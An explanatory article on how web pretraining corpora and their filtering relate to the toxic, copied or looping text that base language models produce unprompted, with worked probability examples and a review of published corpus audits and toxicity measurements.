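# How pretraining data shapes what base language models write unprompted

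## Base models, web corpora and why the two should be linked

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers train it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, called the pretraining corpus. Later training, called post-training, turns some base models into the assistants that people chat with. A base model has had no post-training and produces a plausible next stretch of text, whatever the text is.

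Base models sometimes write unpleasant or useless text, even when given a harmless prompt or none at all. They write insults, copy software licences word for word, wander off the subject or repeat one phrase until they reach the length limit. The corpus is the natural place to look for the cause, since it contains many insults and licences and training rewards a model for resembling it. It is an open question how much of this behaviour one could predict from the corpus alone, knowing how common each kind of content is and how the documents fit together.

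### Predicting the next token

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains training with the sentence "The sky is blue". The input is *The, sky, is* and the targets are the same words moved along by one: *sky, is, blue*. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, added up over the text:

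$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next in the text.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the text is true or decent. Suppose "the sky is" occurs 100 times in a corpus, 70 times before "blue" and 30 times before "grey". A model that gives "blue" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A 90/10 split raises the loss to 0.76, and no split gives a lower loss than 70/30. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the general rule that minimising the loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data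 and the model, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Temperature and top-p sampling are two settings that alter the draw. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so, and near 0 the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 0.95, and discards the others.

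The start-of-document token is a special marker that stands where one document ends and another begins. A model given only this marker has to predict how a document opens, and the text it writes is an unprompted generation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) sampled several open models this way in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. One of them, Comma, has a marker for the beginning of a text. Another, OLMo 3, has a single marker that separates documents in training, so the same marker indicates the end of one text and the start of the next.

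### From a web crawl to a corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies public web pages and shares them for free. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB of uncompressed content. Before training, developers extract the readable text from the markup, then use rules and classifiers to discard most of it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with public training data, shows how much web text filtering can remove. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents, more than a hundred times as many as in the October crawl. They dropped pages whose web addresses contained banned words, roughly 1% of the pool. Further rules removed very short and very long documents, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages with a lot of repeated text. Together these rules cut 76% of the pool, and a filter for English cut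 another 2.5%. At the end, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the original pool. Something common on the internet may therefore be rare in the corpus. The filters can also miss material that their names suggest they catch. For example, a check for banned words in addresses can remove an obscene domain but not an abusive comment thread on a newspaper's site.

Developers then blend the surviving web pages with other sources. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven domains in the pretraining mix of OLMo 2, an earlier model of the same family: web pages, two collections of academic papers, mathematical web pages, proofs with code, encyclopedic text, and ordinary code. The web part comes from a crawl that had already been deduplicated and filtered by rules. A small classifier then ranked the pages, and the mix includes only the top tenth.

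Corpora with different names can overlap. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) pooled several corpora, including three derived from Common Crawl, and removed exact and near duplicates. This eliminated 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because of duplication among those three. Two models trained on differently named corpora therefore provide less independent evidence about web text than they appear to.

### Where generation starts, and how it drifts

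With no prompt, a base model's output depends only on its trained probabilities and the sampling settings. Unprompted output therefore allows the most direct comparison with a corpus, although it is also the least like what users do with a model.

A topic-neutral prompt gives the model a few words that name no subject. Barmina and colleagues used single words from the 100 most common in the language. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) used 36 short openings, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", with no names, no specialist vocabulary and no single right continuation. All sixteen models in that paper had been post-trained, so running them without the usual chat formatting was not the same as running a base model. A topic-neutral prompt can also still suggest a kind of document. For example, another of the paper's openings, "This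 article presents,", would be an odd way to start a forum comment.

Harmless prompts that have a topic are ordinary sentences or questions. Barmina and colleagues took theirs from Tatoeba, a collection of everyday sentences written by volunteers. They discarded any sentence that appeared in the training corpus, because a model might simply continue with the text that followed it there. Checking against OLMo 3's corpus removed 826 of 2,000 English sentences. All these inputs test propensity, which is what a model tends to do when the input isn't designed to provoke the behaviour. To test capability, which is what a model can do when provoked, the same researchers gave models the first 50 tokens of real training documents and checked whether they produced the rest.

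Behavioural drift is a continuation that leaves the subject or turns harmful without any request for this in the prompt. An unprompted sample has no given subject, so it can drift off topic only by leaving the subject it took up itself. Harmful drift includes abuse and threats, and researchers usually measure it with a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely people are to judge a text rude, hateful or abusive. Copied text is a passage that also appears in the corpus, and length matters a great deal in deciding what counts. When Barmina and colleagues looked for outputs that appeared in full in a training document, ordinary sentence prompts mostly produced matches like "Thank you!", so they also counted matches of at least 50 tokens separately.

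Kwon and Zou define looping text as output in which a phrase of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repeats fill at least 5% of the output. Loops are hard to explain by the corpus, because the Olmo 3 developers deleted very repetitive pages before training, and web pages that repeat the same text endlessly are rare to begin with. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, attributes loops to low temperature, because once a pattern has started, the most likely next token is usually the one that continues it.

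That page also shows what Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small base model from the French company Mistral, wrote when given the prompt "List three causes of World War I." at temperature 0.1. The output resembles the text around a question on a homework-help site, with the asker's name, a six-digit user number, a date in November 2013, a "last updated" line stamped five minutes later, a count of the answers, and the answerer's name. The output shown contains no causes. The page describes it as apparently a verbatim fragment of the training corpus. It may be, but the page reports no search of the corpus, and a model that had learned the template could just as well have invented the names and numbers.

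### The corpus as a mixture

The homework page is quite a good guess about which document contains the sentence "List three causes of World War I." Encyclopedias explain the causes of the war but don't tell the reader to list them. The page looks like a malfunction only to someone who expects an answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models as predictive models of their corpus, and prompting as conditioning in the sense of probability theory.

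The simplest theory linking corpus to behaviour makes this precise. The corpus is a mixture of kinds of document, such as recipes, court rulings, licences and abusive rants. Kind *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the documents and has its own distribution over texts, *p<sub>k</sub>*. A model that has learned the corpus then gives a text *x* the probability

$$p(x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(x)$$

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an unprompted model as a weighted mixture of parts, which could be the sources of its training data. Any probability distribution can be split into weighted parts, so the formula holds for every model. The theory's substantive claim is that each source's weight in the model equals its share of the corpus.

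Suppose 2% of the documents in a pretraining corpus are abusive. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would write an abusive text in 2% of samples drawn from the start-of-document token. The chance that 100 samples contain none is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one is abusive. Finding one abusive text in 100 samples is therefore very little evidence that the model is unusually bad. Even in 1,000 samples, the number of abusive texts would typically vary from about 11 to 29 by chance.

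A prompt changes the weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked this out for models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their account each training document comes from a hidden "concept", and the model's continuation is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

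$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt}) \, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}) \, d(\text{concept})$$

Bayes' rule supplies the second factor and is easiest to use with odds. The odds after the prompt equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the prompt is in one kind of document than in the rest. If the odds that a document is abusive start at 2 to 98, or 0.0204, and the prompt is ten times likelier in abusive documents than in others, the odds become 0.204, a probability of about 17%. This can happen even when the prompt contains no rude words, as long as sentences like it are more common in abusive documents.

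The same calculation explains the homework site. If such sites were one document in a thousand, and the instruction about the war were a thousand times more likely to appear on them than elsewhere, the model should write a homework page about half the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, small advantages in probability become near certainties.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial corpus with exactly this hidden structure, and the models learned from examples in the prompt, as the theory requires. But larger models did better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, the only measure that training uses. So two models can fit a corpus equally well by that measure and still respond differently to a prompt, and counting the documents in the corpus could not predict the difference.

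### Documents or tokens

A "share of the corpus" can mean a share of documents or a share of tokens, and the two can differ widely. If 10% of documents have 5,000 tokens and the other 90% have 200, the average length is 500 + 180 = 680 tokens, and the long documents supply 500/680, or 74%, of all tokens. Yet only 10% of unprompted samples start as long documents, because each document has one beginning, whatever its length. If the researcher cuts every sample off at 256 tokens, as Barmina and colleagues did, long documents account for about 12% of the sampled text.

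If the abusive 2% of documents are all short comments, they make up 0.6% of tokens. If they are all long threads, they make up 15%. In both cases, the prediction is that 2% of unprompted samples will be abusive, so an audit that reported only the share of tokens would underestimate the rate by a factor of three in the first case and overestimate it by a factor of seven in the second.

With a prompt, it is less clear whether to start from document shares or token shares. Document shares suit a prompt that reads like the opening of a document, but token shares are arguably better for one that could come from the middle of anything, since long documents have more text after the opening. For the tenfold prompt, document shares give 17%, while token shares give 6% if the abuse is in short comments and 63% if it is in long threads. The choice is complicated further because developers cut and join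 documents for training, so a training sequence can begin mid-document.

Even an exact share of abusive tokens doesn't show how the abuse is spread across documents. A corpus in which 2% of equally long documents are abusive throughout has the same share as one in which every document is abusive for 2% of its length. A model trained on the first corpus should produce a few abusive samples among many clean ones, while a model trained on the second should produce an abusive sentence in nearly every long sample.

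### What has to be true for the sums to work

The mixture account needs the model to be calibrated only in the sense that the probability it gives to a class of texts matches how often that class occurs in the corpus, errors included. Sebastian Raschka lists calibration among the things that pretraining does not directly optimise, but he means confidence about facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the match with the corpus. It considers the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the model's total probability for that set differs from the corpus's total, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down together would lower the loss, so training can still improve the model. The same algebra works for the set of abusive texts.

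Correcting the probability a model assigns to a type of document may barely reduce its loss. If a model assigns 3% probability to abusive documents when they make up 2% of the corpus, correcting the error lowers the loss by 0.002 nats per document. The total loss on a 200-token document, at two nats per token, is 400 nats. A model could therefore assign abusive documents 50% too much probability with no visible effect on its loss.

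Direct tests give the assumption qualified support. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters factual and mathematical questions, drew many answers to each at temperature 1, and grouped the answers by meaning. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples in the largest group was close to the rate at which that group was right. Calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step first, and also after post-training with reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that a model can be calibrated over classes of answer only if it can readily predict, before the first word, which class its answer will fall in. Such early prediction seems plausible for text that is a rant from its first line, but much less so for a forum thread that turns ugly after a thousand tokens.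 The result therefore needs checking before it is extended from trivia questions to other kinds of text.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) found, by contrast, that models' outputs were less varied than their training data. Wu and Farnia took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, let each model continue for two to four tokens, and measured the variety of the continuations as an effective number of distinguishable outputs. OLMo's training data scored 339 and the model 297, even under plain sampling from its full distribution. Pythia and GPT-Neo scored about 8% lower than their training data. This need not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, since a model can get broad classes right and still produce too little variety within each one. But the probability lost by some continuations has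 gone to others, and the measure doesn't show which ones gained it.

The 17% also assumes that the model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, which researchers have tested mostly with coin flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow the rule and that their errors come mainly from bad starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026), with runs of 100 flips, found that smaller models stayed too close to the middle and larger ones often became overconfident. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how examples in the prompt lead a model to adopt a persona, with a discount that makes additional examples count for less than they would for an ideal reasoner. If a model gives the prompt 70% of its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, "ten times likelier" counts as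 "five times likelier", and the 17% falls to 9%.

Samples reflect a model's own probabilities only at temperature 1 with no top-p cut, and published samples rarely meet that condition. Kwon and Zou used temperature 1 with top-p 0.9, and Barmina and colleagues used 0.7 with 0.95. If the first token alone settled whether a text would be abusive, with 2% probability on the abusive token and 98% on another, temperature 0.7 would reduce the 2% to 0.4%, and a top-p of 0.95 would remove it. Low temperature can also inflate a share. If 5% of documents opened with the same licence header and the other 95% were divided evenly among 95 different openings, temperature 0.7 would raise the header's share to 9.5%, because lowering the temperature favours one common opening over many rarer ones. Samples at low temperature will therefore tend to overstate boilerplate and understate anything that people phrase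 in many different ways, which presumably includes most abuse.

Finally, the theory requires one constant mix of data, but real training uses several. *OLMo-Detect* describes OLMo 2's seven-domain mix as only the first of three stages. The largest model went through that mix one and a half times, so it trained on some documents twice and others once. Many developers also finish with midtraining, a late phase on a smaller and more selective mix. For example, Barmina and colleagues tested a model whose developers took Comma, which had trained on two trillion tokens from an English corpus, and trained it on 30 billion more, two-thirds of them Danish. Danish makes up about 1% of the tokens across all of training but 67% in the last phase, and the theory has no rule for choosing which figure to use.

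## What audits find in web corpora

To apply the mixture account, researchers need to know what share of a corpus each kind of document makes up, and they estimate this with an audit. They sample pages, decide which ones have some property, such as being abusive or pornographic, and report the proportion. If 4.1% of a random million pages have the property, the sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points either way. Deciding which pages have the property is much harder than drawing the sample, because nobody can read a million pages. Audits use substitutes for a human reader, and different substitutes give very different results.

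### Ways to label a page

The oldest substitute is a word list. A program counts how often listed words occur on a page and flags the page if the count reaches some threshold. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) did this for 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's late-2020 release. Words from a hate-speech list occurred at least once on 17.8% of the pages, at least three times on 6.4% and at least ten times on 1.2%. They set the threshold at three because lower thresholds raise too many false alarms. A threshold of ten would have flagged less than a fifth as many pages.

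Word lists also remove long pages more often than short ones, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. C4, a corpus that Google built from the April 2019 crawl, excludes every page with a word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without that rule. The rule had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, less than 8%, but those documents held 21% of the tokens.

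Much of what the word-list filter removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Groups of mostly sexual pages held only 31% of the sample, and other groups covered medicine, science, law or politics. The filter deleted 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those it labelled as White-aligned English. An audit using the same word list would have counted all the deleted pages as obscene.

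A random sample also misses rare things. Text that occurs on one page in a million will turn up about once in a sample of a million pages, or not at all, though a corpus of several billion pages holds thousands of examples. A searchable index covers the whole corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a filtered multilingual web corpus, and 95 crawls' worth of pages from a related educational corpus. They searched both corpora for slurs and other offensive words, and most searches took a fraction of a second.

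The matches are hard to turn into a prevalence figure. In the Swiss German text, offensive terms matched an average of 210 pages each when the search software, Elasticsearch, reduced words to their stems, but only 15 when it required the exact word. In the three larger languages, the averages run from about 4,500 to 9,400 matches per term. These averages may be too low, since Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 matches by default. A match also shows only that the words are on the page. A search for a rude German phrase for "shut up" returned, among other things, a page for a rock band's souvenir mug. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages in support of the claim, but also a parenting site's explanation that vaccines don't cause autism.

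A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, so it can take some account of context. Luccioni and Viviano ran two classifiers on the same pages as their word list. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.2% of pages for hate speech, and HateSonar, a simpler statistical model, flagged 4.0%. The word list had flagged 6.4%. These rates are similar, but the methods picked out different pages. The word list caught racial slurs, HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that described violence against ethnic groups. The share of pages flagged by at least one method could be anything from 6.4% to 15.6%, depending on how much the three sets overlap.

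Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scores texts from 0 to 1. In WebText, the roughly eight million documents on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, 4.3% of documents score 0.5 or more, compared with 2.1% in OpenWebText, a public imitation. Both corpora consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to. WebText has the higher share of high-scoring documents even though OpenAI excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums.

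The newest way to audit pages without human readers is to give each page to a large language model, along with written definitions of what to look for. The model can sometimes tell a page that encourages self-harm from a medical article about it, but results depend heavily on which model is used. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote such a prompt and tuned it for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, which then found 79% of the toxic pages in a hand-labelled test set. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Perspective, which needs no prompt, found 51%.

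### Three million pages sorted by intent

Mendu and colleagues used the GPT-4 Omni prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus that draws on many crawls. The model labelled each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. One of these, ideological harm, covers misinformation, radicalisation and social bias. Topical pages, such as a history of riots or a guide to treating eating disorders, discuss a harm without promoting it. Toxic pages promote the harm or explain how to do it.

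| Share of pages | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
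| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A page can be toxic in more than one harm category, so adding up the toxic columns counts some pages more than once. At least 92% of the Common Crawl pages, 91% of the C4 pages and 85% of the FineWeb pages are safe in every category.

Toxic pages vary in kind as well as amount. Explicit pornography accounts for 78% of the toxic sexual pages in Common Crawl, while 52% of those in C4 and FineWeb are milder, such as racy descriptions of people. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation make up 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm. Of the toxic pages on illegal activities, 47% are about smuggling and 33% are about hacking.

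Common Crawl and FineWeb have almost the same total of toxic pages, but more than half of Common Crawl's are sexual, while about 40% of FineWeb's concern self-inflicted harm. If models reproduced their corpora, models trained on these two would write harmful text about equally often but on quite different subjects. A test for obscenity alone would rate the FineWeb model much safer. Mendu and colleagues also built HAVOC, a test of how models continue passages from these pages.

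### Why a filtered corpus can be nearly as toxic as the raw crawl

FineWeb's developers discarded much of the web, but toxic content still makes up 3.9% of the dataset, a surprisingly small improvement on Common Crawl's 4.1%. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxic totals in C4 and FineWeb to keyword filters for sex and hate. The filters reduced sexual content from 2.2% in Common Crawl to 0.9% in FineWeb, but the other four toxic categories rose from a combined 2.1% to 3.4%, which nearly cancels the reduction.

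Filtering can raise one kind of page's share of a corpus by removing other kinds. Common Crawl contains relatively more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to discard, while FineWeb and C4 contain relatively more news, health and law. Suppose 1,000 crawled pages include nine that promote self-harm, the rate in Common Crawl. If a filter deletes 440 of the other pages, the nine make up 1.6% of what remains, which is FineWeb's rate. With stricter filters, the share can rise even if most of the self-harm pages are removed too. The filters for Olmo 3 kept about 15% of documents, and at that level the same rise would occur if 27% of the self-harm pages got through.

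Harmful pages without obscene words plausibly pass quality filters more often than the average page. A page of dangerous diet tips, for example, may be fluent advice in full sentences, much like the health pages these filters are meant to keep. Luccioni and Viviano found something similar for hate speech when they tested a popular quality measure, perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. Their model had learned from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. Of the third of pages it rated best, 0.4% contained at least three sexual terms, compared with 3.1% of the worst third. But DELIMIT, a hate speech detector, flagged 5.8% of the best third and 5.7% of the worst. Pages with low perplexity therefore had less sexual content, but no less of the hate speech that DELIMIT detects.

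Some of the differences between the three samples may reflect changes in the web itself rather than filtering, because C4 comes from a single month in 2019 and FineWeb spans many crawls. C4's self-harm rate of 0.4% shows that filtering doesn't always raise the share of such content. C4's obscenity list may have helped keep that rate low, but it also deleted harmless pages.

### Correcting a share for labelling errors

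An audit reports the share of pages that the method flagged, which differs from the share that are really toxic. The size of the difference depends on two error rates. Recall, *r*, is the proportion of toxic pages that the method flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the proportion of non-toxic pages that it flags by mistake. If the true share is *t*, the observed share *o* is

$$o = r\,t + f\,(1 - t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{o - f}{r - f}$$

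The method flagged 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, and its recall on the hand-labelled test set was 0.79. With that recall, the true share would be 5.2% if the method made no false alarms, about 4.0% (0.031/0.78) if it wrongly flagged 1% of non-toxic pages, and about 1.4% (0.011/0.76) if it wrongly flagged 3%. These false-alarm rates are illustrative, because Mendu and colleagues give none for ordinary web pages. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds, and a larger sample would not reduce this uncertainty.

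The C4 results give some reason to think that a 3% false-alarm rate is too high. The method flagged only 2.1% of C4 pages, including any it flagged correctly, so its false-alarm rate there can hardly exceed 2.1%. Neutral reports of hateful or violent incidents are known to cause false alarms, and C4 has more of them than Common Crawl. If this means that the false-alarm rate is no higher on Common Crawl than on C4, Common Crawl's true toxic share is at least about 2.6%.

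Precision, the proportion of flagged pages that really are toxic, was 0.87 on the test set. It may not be 0.87 for Common Crawl, because the test set is very different from the web. Mendu and colleagues began with a million pages and used a deliberately broad prompt to narrow them to about 50,000 possible cases. They then sampled across topics, added some unrelated pages and had two experts label the resulting 491. Up to 167 of those pages, about a third, were toxic.

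Precision falls when toxic pages are rare, even if the labeller is just as good. A labeller with a recall of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 3% has a precision of 93% when a third of the pages are toxic. When 1.4% are toxic, its precision is 28%, because harmless pages, which produce the false alarms, now far outnumber toxic ones. If the false-alarm rate were 1% and 4.0% of pages were toxic, precision would be 77%.

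The test set's false-alarm rate doesn't apply to Common Crawl either. If 167 of the test pages were toxic, the published figures imply about 20 false alarms among the other 324, or 6%. At that rate, the false alarms on Common Crawl alone would outnumber all the pages the method flagged there. The rate on ordinary pages must therefore be lower, presumably because the test set has many difficult cases, while much of the web consists of pages that are easy to classify, such as shops.

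Recall should carry over better, since it concerns only toxic pages, but it also depends on the mix of harms. It was 87% for sexual content and 57% for ideological harm, so the method probably misses a larger proportion of toxic pages in C4 than in Common Crawl, where pornography dominates. The figure of 0.79 may also be too high. Most of the test pages had first passed the broad prompt, which also ran on GPT-4 Omni, so toxic pages that the model failed to recognise at that stage had little chance of entering the test.

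A better check on precision is to read a random sample of the flagged pages from the corpus itself. The method flagged about 41,000 of the Common Crawl pages, and reading 400 of them would estimate precision to within five percentage points. Recall takes more work to check this way. If the true share were 4.0%, a reader would have to read more than a hundred unflagged pages to find one toxic page the method had missed.

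### An audit that started from a model's output

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears by the age of 13. Its standard corpus contains speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, simplified encyclopedia articles and transcribed conversation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from the previous year's competition could produce toxic text and hate speech, which the organisers had not expected from this corpus. The toxic output made it difficult to keep up a long conversation between such a model and a larger "teacher" model.

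*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model trained on the BabyLM corpus drifts. Asked what it liked to do in summer, the model replied with a series of short, disconnected lines, including "Look, I'm getting so angry." The reply reads like film dialogue, and subtitles make up about a fifth of the corpus.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, audited the BabyLM corpus with two automatic classifiers, which flagged 3.12% of its sentences as toxic and 0.55% as hate speech. They also rebuilt the corpus of Wikipedia articles and books used to train BERT, an older Google model, and found 0.95% and 0.34%. They suspected that the classifiers might be oversensitive because the BabyLM corpus contains so many simple sentences, so they read 200 of the flagged sentences. The vast majority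 were toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language. This is a suitable check on precision because the sentences came from the corpus being audited, but it doesn't measure how many toxic sentences the classifiers missed.

The 3.12% for the BabyLM corpus is a share of sentences and the 4.1% for Common Crawl is a share of pages, so the two are not comparable. If toxic sentences were distributed at random, about 80% of 50-sentence documents in the BabyLM corpus would contain at least one, but far fewer would if those sentences were concentrated in a few violent films.

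For the 2026 competition, the organisers released a corpus cleaned with Trhlik and colleagues' procedure. Trhlik's group had tried both deleting the toxic sentences and having a large language model rewrite them. Unusually, the audit came after the models' behaviour was observed. It confirmed that the corpus contained the kind of text the models had produced, but only comparing models trained on the old and new versions could show that this text caused the behaviour.

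### Text from public comment areas

Pages also contain text that their owners didn't write, such as reader comments, which are an obvious place to look for abuse. An audit that gives each page one label can't show how much of the corpus is comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in public comment areas ends up in training data. The paper is about deliberate manipulation, but the estimate is useful for ordinary comments too. The method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that the text gets through each stage between the web and the corpus.

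They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a December 2025 crawl. In 71.9% of cases the comment text survived when software extracted the readable text from the page. They then applied the filters for Olmo 3. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% for the filters together. The overall estimate is

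$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. This figure is for short test passages that the researchers substituted for the comments in stored copies of the pages. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed the filters, which would raise the total to about 0.18%.

Graf and colleagues point out that the 0.13% estimate for comments is higher than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison understates comments' share of the corpus, because the 0.13% is a share of the crawl and most of the crawl never reaches the corpus. If 15% of crawled pages survive, 0.13% of the crawl becomes nearly 0.9% of the corpus. The estimate depends on one set of filters and on how Common Crawl collects pages, so other developers' methods may give different results. It also covers comments of every sort, most of which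 are presumably harmless.

Filters generally accept or reject whole pages, so a good article can bring in a bad comment thread. The thread may affect a model's behaviour out of proportion to its small share of tokens, because the model trains on documents that begin politely and end in a quarrel.

### Exposure and effect

Even a perfect audit would measure only the text a model could have learned from. Under the mixture account, a model trained on pages like the Common Crawl sample should write toxic text in 4.1% of unprompted samples, and one trained on FineWeb in 3.9%. Mendu and colleagues trained no models on these collections and left the effect of cleaner data to future work. Because training uses several mixes of data, the toxic share of a model's training data can also differ from the share in the audit.

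Agreement between a corpus and a model's output would not prove that the corpus caused the output. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. Each question mentioned people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

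The corpus and the model favor the same group, as we would expect if the model learned its preference from the corpus. But UnifiedQA was also trained further on questions and answers, which could have introduced or strengthened the preference, and C4's text about the two groups differs in many ways besides the tone of nearby words. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. To show one, researchers would have to change the tone of the paragraphs that mention the groups, retrain the model and ask it the same questions.

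## What models write with no prompt or a neutral one

Sampling a finished model takes much less compute than retraining one, but it can't prove that the corpus caused the model's behaviour. The mixture account predicts that unprompted output matches the corpus, and several large sets of samples now allow a rough check of this for toxicity, copying, language and topic.

### Toxic text from the start marker alone

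*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was an early large test, now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. The test used 10,000 unprompted passages each from GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and two sets of 10,000 from CTRL. Each passage was at most 20 tokens long and was scored for toxicity by the Perspective API. GPT-1 was given a full stop and a space instead of a start marker.

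Their measure is expected maximum toxicity, the highest toxicity score that one should expect to find among *n* samples:

$$\text{EMT}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1, \ldots, s_n)\right]$$

They estimated it by drawing *n* passages at random from a model's 10,000, recording the highest score, repeating this 1,000 times and averaging the highest scores. GPT-2 reached 0.65 with 100 passages. All five sets passed 0.5 within 100 passages, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000.

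These figures sound worse than they are, because the measure rises with *n* for any model that ever writes anything toxic, and would for human text too. In WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, 4.3% of documents are toxic, so 100 documents picked from it at random would include at least one toxic document 99% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues also report that 33% of sets of 25 unprompted GPT-2 passages contained at least one with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. A rate per passage is easier to compare with a corpus. If *p* is the chance that a single passage is toxic, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.33, so *p* is about 1.6%.

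That is well under half of WebText's 4.3%, but the difference doesn't show that GPT-2 was cleaner than its corpus. The 4.3% is for whole documents, and a document can score high because of something in its tenth paragraph. The sampling also used a top-p of 0.9, which discards unlikely tokens. A fair comparison would score only the first 20 tokens of each WebText document.

Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents, and another on the most toxic 2%. By the same calculation, the first copy then wrote toxic passages 0.4% of the time and the second 10%. The data clearly changed the behaviour, but nearly every document in the toxic set scored 0.5 or more, so a model that matched the set would write toxic documents almost every time. Perhaps only a tenth of the second copy's passages were toxic because they were openings,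 and even a toxic article tends to open with an ordinary headline. The extra training may also have been too short to complete the change.

The differences between the original models roughly follow their training data. GPT-1, which was trained on books, reached high toxicity scores with the fewest samples, and Perspective rated 9.1% of a sample of sentences from its corpus as toxic. GPT-2 and CTRL, whose web data overlap, had similar curves. GPT-3's curve also resembled GPT-2's, and OpenAI had designed GPT-3's corpus to be similar to GPT-2's.

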